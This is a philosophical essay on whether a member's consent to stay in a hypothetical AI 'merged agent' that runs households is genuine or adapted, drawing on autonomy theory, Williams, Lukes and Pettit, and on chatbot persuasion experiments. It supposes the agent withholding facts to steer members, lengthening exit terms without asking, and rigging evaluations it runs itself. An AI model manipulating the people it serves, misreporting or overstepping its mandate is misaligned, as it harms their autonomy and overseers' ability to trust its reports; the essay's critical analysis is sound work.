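Christman can imagine, for any process that seems to destroy autonomy, someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. He thinks it would be wrong to call her nonautonomous only because her methods are unconventional. Suppose the agreement Ana signed when she joined warned her that membership might change what she wanted. It is unclear whether, by signing, she consented to losing the wish to leave.

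A vague warning probably wouldn't be enough. Bioethicists usually object to patients giving general consent to whatever a doctor thinks appropriate, though since 2018 American rules have let people who donate blood in a trial authorise its use in any future trial. Ana's signature might cover coming to enjoy street parties. But her wish to leave protected her against all the other changes, so the agreement should at least have said explicitly that she might lose it.

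Even if it did, taking the agreement back would be a problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is fairly easy to accept a patient's request that her doctors decide for her unless she asks to resume control. Ana's agreement could have the same form, but the change she agreed to would remove any wish to resume control. If a drug made people love taking part in trials, everyone in its trial could withdraw at any time but nobody would, and that should worry an ethics board. Many people think nobody can sign away the right to leave a trial. Ana would keep her right to leave, but it would no longer protect her because she would never want to use it.

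Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman tries to guard against a change of this kind. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes the story. A young socialist who will inherit vast estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to give it, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. Years later he does ask, and she refuses because she made her promise to the young man and only he could release her.

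On Parfit's theory, a person's identity over time consists in overlapping psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, and when these grow weak we can speak of a new self. Ana could ask a neighbour to hold part of her savings outside the merged agent, and to keep them there even if she later asked for them. But the merged agent also has an agreement with the earlier Ana, who accepted that it might change her. By Parfit's reasoning, the later Ana might be unable to cancel that agreement.

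Beck objects that Parfit also thinks nobody can bind another person with a promise, so if the middle-aged Russian is a new self, the young one gave away somebody else's inheritance. Parfit's theory would make the Russian's wife a widow, since the man she married no longer exists. Beck adds that such changes are a matter of degree. The Russian keeps many of his memories and traits, so he may keep some right to release his wife.

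Ana's advance consent raises the same difficulty. If the Ana who renews is a new self, the Ana who joined had no right to overrule her successor's wish to leave. If she is the same self, which seems much more likely after four years, her original agreement still counts, but she can replace it with a new decision, and we still need to know whether that decision is genuine.

L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, which she calls transformative, change what we know or value so radically that we can't understand beforehand what they would do to us. If Ana couldn't know what it would be like not to care about independence, she agreed to the risk without understanding an important part of it.

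That alone probably doesn't invalidate her consent, or hardly anyone could validly agree to become a parent. The Stanford encyclopedia reports two kinds of reply. Some philosophers think her consent is valid if the people asking for it gave her a fair opportunity to decide. Others think she can consent if she knows she doesn't fully understand and prefers to go ahead anyway. Both replies work best when nobody knows what will happen. A merged agent might be able to predict much better than Ana could how membership would change her. If it kept that forecast to itself, it would not have given her a fair opportunity to decide.

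How the new values arise also matters. Richard Pettigrew's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), a post on the Blog of the APA, describes Holt, who never wanted children but has one under pressure from a partner and an unjust society. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenthood, and games that once seemed dull now seem a way to bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to a second child, that consent will be fully effective, because the new preferences came from paying attention to the child. He contrasts Holt with a patient who agrees to risky surgery because everything she has read and heard treats an unproductive life as worthless. She can make up her own mind, but lacks the alternative ideas she would need to do it well.

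### Verdicts on the three versions of Ana

The accounts agree about the Ana who learned something, but not about the other two.

| | She learned something | She gave up | The agent steered her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual three conditions | Valid | Valid if she understood the costs | Invalid if the agent owed her the missing facts |
| Frankfurt | Her own wish | Her own if she endorses it | Her own if she endorses it |
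| Dworkin | Her own wish | Her own unless something subverted her reflection | Doubtful, since curating may subvert reflection |
| Friedman | Her own wish | Her own if it fits her other desires and principles | Her own if it fits her other desires and principles |
| Christman | Her own wish | Her own if she would have accepted the change without deceiving herself | Not her own if she would have resisted |
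| Agreement in advance | Not needed | Covered if the agreement named this change | Covered only if she also agreed to the agent withholding facts |

In the case where Ana learned something, she still cares about the wetland as much as before and has only changed her mind about how to protect it. If the planning office turned out to be wrong, she would want to leave again.

Christman's verdict on the Ana who gave up depends on how she did it. If she told herself that the wetland was mostly mud, she deceived herself and fails the test. But she passes if she noticed that she minded less each month and was relieved. Colburn would still object if she thought leaving was worthless only because it was out of reach.

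Frankfurt's account cannot distinguish steering from giving up if Ana is equally happy with the result. The ordinary requirement that consent be informed handles this case better than the theories of autonomy do. Any reasonable person thinking of leaving would want to know that forty of the forty-two households that left had done well. An adviser that knew this and told Ana only about the other two did not obtain her informed consent.

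The information requirement also has a limit. Suppose the merged agent tells her about the forty households only after she has been content for three years. She is now competent, informed and under no pressure, and she renews. Only the history of her wish to stay distinguishes her from a member whom nobody steered. Pettigrew's contrast suggests looking at what she did in those three years. If she got to know the families whose heating her membership helps to pay for, she may have found good reasons of her own to stay. If she heard about them only in the merged agent's reports, she is more like the surgical patient.

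### The case for and against honouring adapted consent

Almost everybody has limited options and has adjusted to them. If that were enough to undermine consent, few people could validly marry or accept a job. Pettigrew also describes a gay man in a homophobic society who prefers to solve his problems alone. He can't overcome oppression that way, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists, and over time their shared work becomes a large part of what gives his life meaning. He would now choose to win with them even if he could win alone. His preference is adaptive, and oppression caused it, but Pettigrew hesitates to say that the man's choices aren't autonomous. Ana could have come to care about the other households in much the same way.

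Some philosophers would defend Ana's consent even in the case where the agent steered her. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a person's decisions less autonomous. If so, Ana's complaint should be that the merged agent treated her badly, not that the decision wasn't hers.

Discounting an adult's "yes" also denies her the last word about her own life, because someone else must decide instead. A court or relative who overruled Ana would need to know whether she had given up on leaving or had sensibly chosen the best of several bad options, and these can look identical from the outside. If they got it wrong, they could take away the best option she had.

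Critics reply that voluntary consent doesn't always settle the matter. John Stuart Mill condemned Mormon polygamy but thought the state should not suppress it, since the women took part voluntarily. Enoch considers this a rare failure by Mill, because he didn't ask how the women's wills had been shaped. Similarly, giving Ana the final decision does little to protect her if somebody else has determined what she will decide.

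Consent is also supposed to protect people, which it can do only if they would refuse bad terms. Suppose Ana, having given up on leaving, would have signed whatever the merged agent put in front of her. Her signature would then not protect her, even if this year's terms happened to be good.

The comparison with marriage and jobs is weakened by the fact that some decisions require more robust consent than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical consent needs to be more robust when an intervention is risky, has large effects or involves controversial values, and when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and no supervision. Membership has large effects and involves disputed values, and the merged agent may gain if Ana stays. So her consent could fall short even if it would be enough for a lower-stakes decision, such as joining a choir.

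The defenders seem right about the Ana who gave up, as long as she understood the drawbacks and nobody misled her. Her consent is valid, though it may be regrettable, and it doesn't justify whatever made leaving so hard. But the critics seem right about the Ana whom the agent steered. Even if Taylor is right that she decided autonomously, an agent that withheld the most relevant facts from her shouldn't be able to rely on her decision.

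Ana might still be able to make the wish her own. Enoch suggests that a person could do this by understanding what was wrong with how a preference arose and then endorsing it anyway. This would let Ana remove the doubt herself, without anyone overruling her. But Enoch adds that her motives for endorsing it would probably have to be free of the same defect. If the merged agent had also taught her that it is kind to keep worrying news from people, her approval of how it treated her would not be enough.

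## Consent judged by the power that produced it

The merged agent could also use Ana's contentment to defend itself. Suppose a regulator asks why one agent should control the affairs of 5,000 households, and the agent replies that 94% of them said they were happy in its latest survey. Ana's approval permits the agent to manage her own money, but now it also helps to justify the agent's power over everyone, including the unhappy households. Accounts of consent based on a member's reflection and history deal with the first use of her approval. To judge the second, we also need to know whether the agent's power produced the approval it cites.

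### Williams's critical theory principle

In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2005) asked what separates a state's authority from plain terror. His answer begins with states' claim that people would be wrong to resist them, a claim mere conquerors need not make. A state that makes this claim owes each of those people a justification of its power. The citizens of ancient Sparta made no such claim about the Helots, whom they held in slavery. They regarded the Helots as enemies, and for a time Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on them when taking office. A merged agent makes the claim if it holds Ana to two years' notice and tells her neighbours that anyone who leaves early is breaking faith.

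Williams takes it as an axiom that power does not justify itself. Rulers could evade this by drilling people into accepting their rule and then citing that acceptance as justification. Under the critical theory principle, however, people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power in need of justification produced it.

Applied to the survey, the argument goes like this:

1. The merged agent's power over its members does not justify itself.
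2. The agent offers its members' acceptance as the justification.
3. The agent's power produced that acceptance.
4. Acceptance that a power has produced adds nothing to the case for that power.
5. So the members' acceptance does not justify the agent's power.

This conclusion is fairly narrow. A restaurant that writes its own reviews may still serve excellent food. Similarly, the agent may be justified on other grounds, such as lower bills, and Ana may even be right to be happy.

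The third premise is the difficult one. Williams calls the principle sound but admits that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" coercive power. Ugur Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, notes that Williams also never fully defines "coercive", and starts from a narrow reading that covers violence, credible threats and prohibitively high costs. Under this reading, a two-year notice period might be coercive, but a selective news digest probably wouldn't be.

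An earlier version of the principle fits the merged agent better. In *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams (2002) requires that the power of an advantaged party be the basic cause of the acceptance, but not that the power be coercive. If the power is the basic cause, Williams concludes that the arrangement is to that extent unjust, which is a stronger claim than that the acceptance doesn't count. The powerful party need not be lying, since Williams thinks the interesting cases are those in which both sides believe the justification for the arrangement. People may also complain a good deal, as long as they mostly accept the arrangement and bring up their children to accept it.

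Ana's original agreement passes the test easily, because the agent had no power over her before she joined. Mia never made an agreement like that, because she grew up inside the merged agent and it already ran her household when she formed her first opinion of it.

The objection that a belief's cause does not settle whether it is true applies to some of what the agent might tell the regulator. If the agent says that members pay £300 a year less than outsiders, the regulator can check the figure, and it doesn't matter who taught Ana to believe it. But if the agent says only that its members approve, their approval is its whole argument, so the regulator has good reason to ask where that approval came from.

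### How a merged agent differs from a school

The third premise also seems true of many good institutions. Most children have no choice about going to school. Parents shape the adults who later thank them, and states teach their citizens much of the history and law that the citizens use to judge the state. If acceptance never counted when power had produced it, hardly any family or government could appeal to anyone's approval.

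The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed judging beliefs by whether people would accept them in a discussion free of improper power. Williams doubts that anyone can say in advance, and in general terms, which kinds are improper, and he does not try to imagine belief without influence. Even a good argument has power over the people it persuades. Pupils may listen at first because they have to, and later because a good teacher has won them over, which is another kind of power.

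Williams instead limits the principle by asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Someone who learned geography only because the law made her attend school can fully understand this and still believe that the Nile flows north.

The answer depends partly on what else people believe. If they judged the history of a belief entirely by their present beliefs, almost anything would pass. If an outsider judged it by entirely different ones, the question would do little work. So Williams describes a series of thoughts that begins with what people already believe and leads them to examine it. Mia's version might be:

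1. The merged agent runs our household fairly.
2. I believe this only because the agent taught me to.
3. The agent can vouch for the arrangement only if the arrangement is sound, because its standing as my teacher comes from that same arrangement.
4. The agent's reasons for teaching me this would apply even if it were false, since it keeps its power when members approve.

After the fourth thought, Mia has no reason to take the agent's word that it treats her household fairly, but she hasn't shown that it treats them unfairly. In Williams's account, people who reach this point conclude that the system is unjust and always was, because without the story that justified it they can see only power. That conclusion would be premature for a merged agent with other evidence in its favour. If outside auditors had checked the household's bills and found them fair, the agent could offer Mia a justification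 that didn't depend on its own word.

The agent may also have taught Mia arithmetic, but her last two thoughts don't apply to those lessons. The agent has nothing to gain from her believing that seven eights are 56, and its lessons will have shown her how to check the answer by counting. Williams draws the same contrast between moral instruction that supports a hierarchy and ordinary mathematics lessons.

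Families are a harder case, because parents do gain by teaching their children that parents deserve respect. But most children also hear from teachers, grandparents and other people's parents. Parental power also weakens with time. By thirty, a woman can reconsider her upbringing while living in her own home, where her parents' displeasure does her little harm. Mia, by contrast, would be judging the merged agent at that age while it held her savings and chose her news.

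State schools that teach children to admire the state are somewhere in between. Adults who can read a hostile newspaper and vote the government out have had some chance to lose their patriotism. If the state prevents this, their patriotism deserves the same suspicion as Mia's contentment. A merged agent could make its members' consent less suspect by letting outsiders teach their children and making it easy for adults to live outside for a while. Being an AI agent doesn't rule this out, but an agent that handles everything for a household would have to make room for it deliberately.

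Some members may never have even the first of Mia's thoughts. Williams contrasts people who accept a story about justice with the people of *Brave New World*, whose rulers have dulled their reflection so much that the question of justice doesn't arise. A household that has never wondered whether the agent's power is fair hasn't accepted a justification for it. The agent can report that such a household is happy, but it would be wrong to count the household among those that approve of the agent's authority.

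Aytac argues that the principle still rules out too much, at least as a test of a state's legitimacy. People may accept a state's authority because its power over others is part of their own identity. Suppose Ben is proud to belong to a merged agent that makes energy companies back down. The principle discounts his approval because the agent's power produced it. But the agent exercised that power over the energy companies, and nobody has dominated Ben. Aytac concludes that the circular justifications the principle detects are not always signs of domination, and proposes limiting the principle to those that are.

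That seems a reasonable amendment. The regulator could then give some weight to Ben's pride and discount the approval of members who warmed to the agent only after its notice period had made leaving look hopeless. Ben's pride would still be no answer to a complaint from the energy companies.

### Who made the members content?

Even the narrower principle requires evidence that the agent's power produced the members' approval. Steven Lukes makes the best-known argument that power can do this in *Power* (2021), first published in 1974. He compares three views of power. On the first, we find out who has power by seeing who wins open disagreements. The second adds the power to keep an issue off the agenda, so that people with a grievance never get a decision on it. The third adds the power to shape what people believe and want, so that they have no grievance.

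A merged agent could exercise power over Ana in all three ways. It could overrule her about the wetland, leave her complaint off the agenda for the members' meeting, or influence her until she no longer minded. An investigator could find evidence of the first in the minutes and of the second in a file of unanswered letters. The third would leave no complaint to find, because Ana would be content. Lukes objects to treating the absence of grievances as proof of genuine agreement because doing so rules out manipulated agreement by definition.

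Lukes finds a good description of the third kind in John Stuart Mill's work on the subjection of women. According to Mill, other masters relied on fear to keep their slaves obedient, but men wanted women to obey willingly and used "the whole force of education" to make them do so.

Elster replied that Lukes's claim is ambiguous. It could mean that rulers deliberately produce the wants that suit them, or only that people's wants benefit the rulers. Elster finds the first implausible because he thinks resignation is essentially a by-product, a state nobody can bring about by aiming at it. Ordering someone to be spontaneous fails for a similar reason. On the second reading, the rulers' benefit does not by itself explain people's wants, just as the benefit to umbrella sellers does not explain rain. To explain the wants by their usefulness to rulers, we would need a mechanism by which that usefulness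 helps produce or maintain them.

Lukes gives three answers. First, it is far from obvious that resignation can't be induced on purpose. Second, power can shape people's wants without anyone intending it to. Third, the missing mechanism may be some kind of feedback that encourages subjects to think in ways that benefit their rulers. But Lukes agrees with Elster that anyone who alleges manipulation must have evidence of it.

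The first answer looks stronger for AI systems than it did for kings. Researchers have set up chatbots to push people's opinions in a chosen direction, and the opinions shifted, so deliberately trying to change minds does not always defeat itself. The third answer also fits an agent that has an incentive to influence its members. If the merged agent regularly retrains on which reports led to renewals, its reports might become soothing because soothed members renew, even though nobody planned it. That would be the mechanism Elster asks for, but a critic would still have to show that the agent trains this way and that the reports had an effect.

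Elster's warning therefore holds. Contentment that helps the merged agent is not by itself evidence that the agent caused it. Even knowing that a member is content may be only weak evidence that the agent shaped its members' wants. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that the agent has or hasn't shaped them. If it has, 90% of members will be content. If it hasn't, 80% will be, because the service is good or because they have, without the agent's influence, given up on leaving. Learning that Ana is content then raises the probability that the agent has shaped its members' wants from 50% to about 53%.

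The agent's benefit from Ana's contentment doesn't change that calculation, because the agent benefits just as much from contentment it has earned. Its motive might justify starting above 50%, but her contentment would still move the figure only slightly.

She may not be content at all. Lukes discusses the political scientist James Scott, who argued that powerless people often only pretend to accept their position. Members who expect the agent to read their survey answers may do the same.

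On Lukes's account, an effect on someone is an exercise of power only if it goes against their interests, so someone who accuses the agent of dominating Ana must also show that its influence went against hers. Lukes originally suggested identifying people's real interests by what they choose when they are relatively independent of the powerful party. Ted Benton asked how anyone would know when people were independent enough, and why choices made in those conditions should have special authority. Lukes now accepts that there is no single correct list of a person's real interests, and that what counts as one depends partly on what we are trying to explain. Two investigators could therefore agree about everything the agent did to Ana and still disagree about whether it had dominated her.

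The regulator can't treat the survey as proof that the agent manipulated anyone, or as an independent endorsement of the agent. The agent chose to rely on the survey and has the records of what it told its members, so it seems fair to expect the agent to show where their approval came from.

### Berlin and Pettit on closed exits

Ana may have another complaint, which doesn't depend on what made her content. Isaiah Berlin argued that freedom depends on the options open to people, including some that they don't want now but might come to want. If freedom consisted in satisfying one's desires, a ruler could make people free by conditioning them to lose every desire he had decided not to satisfy. Suppose Ana wants to do ten things and the merged agent's rules prevent four of them. If she loses interest in those four, the share of her wants that she can act on rises from 60% to 100%, but the rules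 haven't changed and, on Berlin's view, she is no freer.

Elster agrees that neither manipulation nor sour grapes can make anyone free, but he makes an exception for Stoic character planning. This exception does little to support the merged agent's case, because if Ana has made herself free in the Stoic sense, the credit belongs to her and she still can't leave.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit extended Berlin's argument. Berlin often described options as doors, and held that a person is free only if the doors are open, including those she doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must also be no doorkeeper who could shut them at will. Otherwise people could make themselves free by flattering the doorkeeper, which is no more plausible than making themselves free by adapting their wants.

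Suppose the merged agent lets any household leave within a week but can change that rule whenever it likes. Ana is careful never to annoy it, and it never changes the rule. Berlin's argument gives her no obvious complaint, since the exit is open. On Pettit's view she is still not free to leave, because she can do so only while the agent is willing to let her, and he would object to that power even if the agent had never used it. Aytac notes that this differs from Williams's idea of domination, which seems to require that someone has exercised power.

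Pettit objects only to power that the people subject to it cannot adequately control. Condemning every power that anyone holds over anyone else would be far too demanding. If the agent could change the exit rule only with the approval of an independent court, and Ana could challenge the change there, the agent would no longer be the kind of doorkeeper that worries him. Requiring a vote of all 5,000 households might not give her enough control, because the other 4,999 could vote to keep her in.

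John Locke imagined a sleeping man whom others carry into a room with a person he has longed to see, and then lock in. He wakes up delighted and stays willingly. Locke's point was that the man's staying is voluntary even though he is not free to leave. It seems natural to add that the people who locked the door without asking have wronged him, even if he never tries to leave.

In the version of the case where Ana learned that her membership protects what remains of the wetland, her consent to stay is valid on any of the main accounts. A month after she renews, the merged agent lengthens her notice period from one month to two years without asking her. She had no plans to leave, so she may not mind, but her agreement to let the agent run her affairs did not include letting it restrict her ability to leave.

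It is a poor defence for the agent to say that it has taken nothing Ana would have used. A neighbour who hid her passport would have the same poor defence if she never went abroad. Ana has also lost some protection, because she would now have to wait two years to leave if she changed her mind. In the meantime, the agent has less reason to listen to her.

A member who can't leave hasn't always been wronged. If Ana had asked for a three-year lock-in, or had knowingly accepted a long contract because it was cheap, she would have agreed to the restriction. If she hasn't agreed to it, the agent should restore her option to leave, whether or not she wants to use it. It should not cancel her membership, which she wants and has validly agreed to.

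## Testing whether a member's wish to stay is adapted

Giving Ana back an easy way to leave would also help show whether she wants to stay only because leaving looked hopeless. Outsiders could learn more by telling her how she came to hold her view, bringing in an adviser from outside the merged agent, comparing her with similar people who live outside it, and checking which capabilities she has lost. Nobody has run these five tests on a merged agent, so evidence of how well they might work comes mostly from experiments with chatbots. All five can mislead even an honest investigator, and the merged agent could easily rig them if it ran them itself.

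### Open the exit and ask again

Suppose an outside body caps the cost of leaving, makes the merged agent hand over each household's records in a form a new delegate can use, and makes sure Ana knows about both changes. A few months later, the outside body asks whether she still wants to stay. If she doesn't, and nothing else important has changed, her earlier wish probably depended on how hard it was to leave, since adapted wants tend to reverse when circumstances change. If she does still want to stay, necessity does not sustain the wish now.

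A wish to stay that survives testing is weaker evidence than one that disappears. Ana might want to stay because she is attached to the agent, or because she still has a false idea of how people who left earlier fared. Kanwal and Tran point out that asking people about their preferences helps to form those preferences, so the wording of the question also matters. "Would you give up your membership?" may get more loyal answers than "Would you like to run your own affairs?"

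A trial period outside the merged agent would probably reveal more than any question. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which some people lost access to Facebook for a time. They followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. But leaving a merged agent differs from giving up Facebook because the member may have to take over tasks such as filing taxes. A month outside might show Ana only how tiresome switching is, while a year would give her time to relearn old skills but also to adapt to being outside.

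The option to leave should stay open. If it were available for only one week, some members might rush to leave because the chance was about to end, and others would have no time to reconsider.

A merged agent running the trial could schedule it for the coldest months, pass on the records slowly, and then truthfully report that nearly everyone came back.

### Tell her how she came to want it

An investigator could use the record to show Ana that the merged agent told her about two households that lost money but not about forty that did well, and that she lost interest in leaving over the following months. If she then no longer wants to stay, her wish depended on not knowing how it had formed. If she still wants to stay, she may accept how the wish developed, as Christman's test requires, or the agent's selective account may still be influencing her even though she knows about it.

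Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, report what is probably the nearest experiment. They secretly marked a random fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book using either a search engine or an AI agent. When they told the agent to push sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those using a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top. Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar, and about a third kept the book.

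The researchers then revealed what they had done, named the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people whom the agent had tried to persuade, and by 1.2 points in the search group. Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it. We can't tell from this result whether they had found a book they liked or the agent's sales pitch was still working.

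The 5-point fall is also hard to interpret. Salvi and colleagues attribute it to reactance, and the fall was just as large among people who were warned at the start and saw "Sponsored" labels throughout. Ana might likewise reject membership because she is angry at the merged agent and find a month later that she still wants to belong, so it would be worth asking her again then.

Specific information seems to help more than a general warning. As Dolan reported, warning people that a writing assistant was biased did not reduce its effect on their opinions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label saying they were dealing with AI. It rose by only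 6.3 points among people who also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim.

These people learned of the chatbot's aim before the conversation, but Ana would learn of the agent's influence years too late. Even with the disclosure, half the effect remained, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people might take less notice of such disclosures as they get used to them.

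In their experiment, the survey platform showed the disclosure and the chatbot had no information about who had seen it, so it couldn't adjust. A merged agent that described its own influence could admit something minor and leave out the forty households. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise that a disclosure based on the operator's reports can mislead, and recommend making disclosures binding and open to audit.

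### Bring in an outside adviser

An adviser with full access to the records could give Ana the best case for leaving. If one fact changes her mind, such as the success of the forty households, her wish to stay depended on not knowing it. If she hears the whole case and still wants to stay, missing information is probably not the reason.

However, she might change her mind only because the adviser is persuasive. A short conversation with an AI can shift people's views considerably, and an adviser working for a rival coalition would have a reason to try. To check for this, the organisers could randomly assign each member an adviser who argues for leaving or one who argues for staying. If members moved whichever way the adviser pushed, the organisers could learn little about adaptation from their changes of mind.

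Software could also help Ana judge the merged agent's advice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes an AI's manipulative tactics to the person talking to it. People who had the interface changed their beliefs less and trusted the AI's intentions less, with an average trust rating of 3.51 compared with 5.02 for people without it. Their opinion of the AI changed more than their intention to rely on its advice, so Ana might come to distrust the merged agent but still follow its advice. Trust in AI in general fell in both groups, so she might also discount an honest outside adviser if it were an AI.

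If the merged agent chose the adviser, it could pick one that usually favours membership, or hand over only some of the records.

### Compare her with people outside

Suppose 85% of members want to belong, but only 60% of similar households outside would like to join. Membership may have changed what people want, but the gap could also arise because people who liked the idea were more likely to join and members who came to dislike it were more likely to leave. The outsiders aren't a neutral standard either, because some may have soured on membership when they couldn't get in. The merged agent may have affected them too, which is the baseline problem again.

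A lottery would remove some of these doubts. If too many households applied and the organisers drew lots for the places, the winners and losers would be alike on average at the start, so membership would be the likely cause of any large gap between them three years later. It still wouldn't be clear whether members had adapted or had learned that the service was good.

The organisers could measure the effect of the closed exit by giving a random half of the existing members an easy way out. Suppose that after a year 90% of the members without it want to stay, compared with 70% of the members who have it. The closed exit then adds 20 points to the share who want to stay. A regulator could use that figure to decide how far to discount the agent's survey, but not to identify the members whose wishes had adapted, since a member such as Ana might want to stay even with an easy way out.

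A merged agent that ran the comparison would decide who counted as similar. It would also have far better records on its members than on the households that left, and could easily lose track of the ones that were doing well.

### Check which capabilities she has lost

An assessor could ask Ana to compare two insurance policies, plan a year's spending and explain one of the merged agent's decisions, all without its help. The assessor would learn much more by comparing her results with those from the day she joined, because she may never have been good at these tasks.

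A steep decline would show that leaving had become harder for Ana and that she was less able to judge whether to go, but not that her wish had adapted. Carl, who always hated paperwork, would do equally badly, though he has wanted the same thing all along. Losing a skill also may not matter much. Sharma and colleagues count the loss as disempowering only if the person needs the skill to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. Ana can forget the tax rules without being disempowered, but she needs to be able to tell when an agent is serving her badly.

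The assessor should test what Ana can do, not whether she values doing it. Begon discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes's worry that the capabilities approach will dismiss disabled people who say they flourish without something on its list. This risks circularity, because people with reliable preferences are supposed to settle the list, but their preferences may count as reliable only if they value what is on it. Marking Ana down for not caring about independence would repeat the mistake.

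If the merged agent set the tasks, it could choose the few that it had left her to do herself.

### Measures of influence and retained power

Recent attempts to measure how AI systems affect people's autonomy could help with parts of these tests. For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) sent 3,000 simulated requests to each of 25 models and scored six kinds of behaviour, such as leaving important decisions to users and not steering them away from their own values. Average scores for the six ranged from 24% to 42%. Anthropic's models supported users' agency most overall but did worst at respecting unusual values. The models tested are now old, but households could use the same method to screen a merged agent before joining. The method can't show how four years of membership affected Ana, because each test is a single exchange with an imaginary user.

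Sharma and colleagues built classifiers and ran them on real conversations. One rates a user's reliance on AI at four levels, from treating it as one tool among many to being unable to function without it. Signs of actual harm were more common at the higher levels. The main classifier was within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, which is less impressive on a scale with only four levels. It also rates one conversation at a time, and a change that took a year, as Ana's did, may not show in any single conversation. Outsiders could use such classifiers to flag a possible problem, but not to establish that a member's wish to stay is adapted.

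The most relevant measure ignores what people currently want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by the range of goals she could attain if she had them. For each possible goal, C is the probability that she would attain it, reduced for any delay. With the setting they favour, her power in bits is

I = log2(C1² + C2² + ... + Cn²)

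Suppose that when Ana joined, she could have attained any one of eight goals for certain, four of which involved living outside the merged agent. Ignoring delay, her power was log2(8), or 3 bits. If her chance of attaining each of those four falls to one half, the sum of the squared chances is 4 + 4 × 0.25 = 5, and her power is about 2.3 bits. If the exit closes completely, her power falls to 2 bits. Her score is the same whether she longs to leave or has stopped caring, so adaptation can't hide the loss. Fading skills should also lower the score, because C depends on how she would really behave, mistakes included.

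Heitzig and Potham have so far worked this out only in theory. The calculation needs a model of the world, and they warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate one, leading to "wishful thinking". They also say that an AI maximising people's power might give them false beliefs about each other if that raised the total. A merged agent that calculated its own members' scores could therefore greatly overstate their power.

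The score can also include goals that Ana could attain only with the agent's help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that an option can still exist when a person can no longer reach it through her own actions. Some measures of lost options would show no change in that case. For example, Ana might be able to live outside only if the merged agent agreed to arrange it. Outsiders could calculate her score with and without the agent's help and track the difference. That would improve the check on her capabilities, but it wouldn't show whether her wish to stay had adapted.

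### How often a test would be wrong

Suppose 1,000 members say they want to stay, and for 200 of them that wish is adapted. A test correctly flags 80% of those 200 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 800.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not adapted | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The test flags 240 of the 1,000 people, 80 of them wrongly, and misses 40 who have adapted. If it flags Ana, the probability that she has adapted rises from 20% to 67%. If only 50 of the 1,000 had adapted, the same test would catch 40 of them and wrongly flag 95 others, so most flags would be wrong.

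If the errors of two such tests were independent, flagging only people who fail both would wrongly flag just 8 people, though it would miss 72. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent. For example, the investigator who tells Ana her history and the adviser who argues for leaving might both rely on the merged agent's records, and a gap in those records would mislead both.

These error rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. To learn that a test catches 80% of adapted members, somebody must already know which members have adapted. The experiment with a random half of the members could at best estimate how many have adapted.

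### What a flag permits

If a court removed all 240 people from the merged agent, 80 of them would lose an arrangement they had wanted for reasons unrelated to being unable to leave. The other 160 might not benefit either. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and good for her from another. When Ana joined, she might have been dismayed to learn that she would later be content, but by year four she may have built a good life around that contentment.

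If the 240 instead got a cheaper exit, an independent adviser and another chance to answer, the 80 would lose perhaps an afternoon. The 40 whom the test missed would get none of this, which is a good reason to offer it to all 1,000 if the households can afford to.

Even this could be insulting. Calling a woman's preference adaptive seems to imply that she is a poor judge of her own life, and people given the label often have little power already. In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (2014), Rosa Terlazzo takes this objection seriously and distinguishes two kinds of respect. Primary recognition respect means letting people live by their own convictions. Secondary recognition respect means treating them as authorities on their own good, whose convictions might be right. An official who let Ana stay but dismissed whatever she said about membership would show her only primary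 recognition respect.

Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum's account has this fault. Suppose two women both believe that it is wrong for women to go to school. One went to school and the other never had the chance. Both later have every opportunity, think hard about the belief and keep it. On one reading of Nussbaum, the woman who went to school counts as an authority on the matter, but the other is treated as having an adapted preference unless she changes her mind. Someone who has suffered deprivation would then also lose her standing to speak about it.

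Terlazzo suggests calling a preference adaptive if the person would be very unlikely to hold it after careful reflection in better circumstances. This puts the blame on the circumstances. The label becomes a reason to give her room to reconsider, and a preference she keeps after reconsidering no longer counts as adaptive. Terlazzo's *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016) develops this into an account of autonomy that sets requirements for the options a person has but none for the option she prefers.

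For Ana, a flag would be a reason to restore her options and ask again, and it would lapse if she still wanted to stay. It is hard to decide when her circumstances are good enough. An official who disliked merged agents could keep improving her options and repeating the question until she agreed to leave, so the households should settle in advance what conditions are good enough and how many times to ask. Some members would also keep a wish that really had adapted. On Terlazzo's approach, others would have to accept their answer, which seems reasonable if it avoids overruling people who know what they want.

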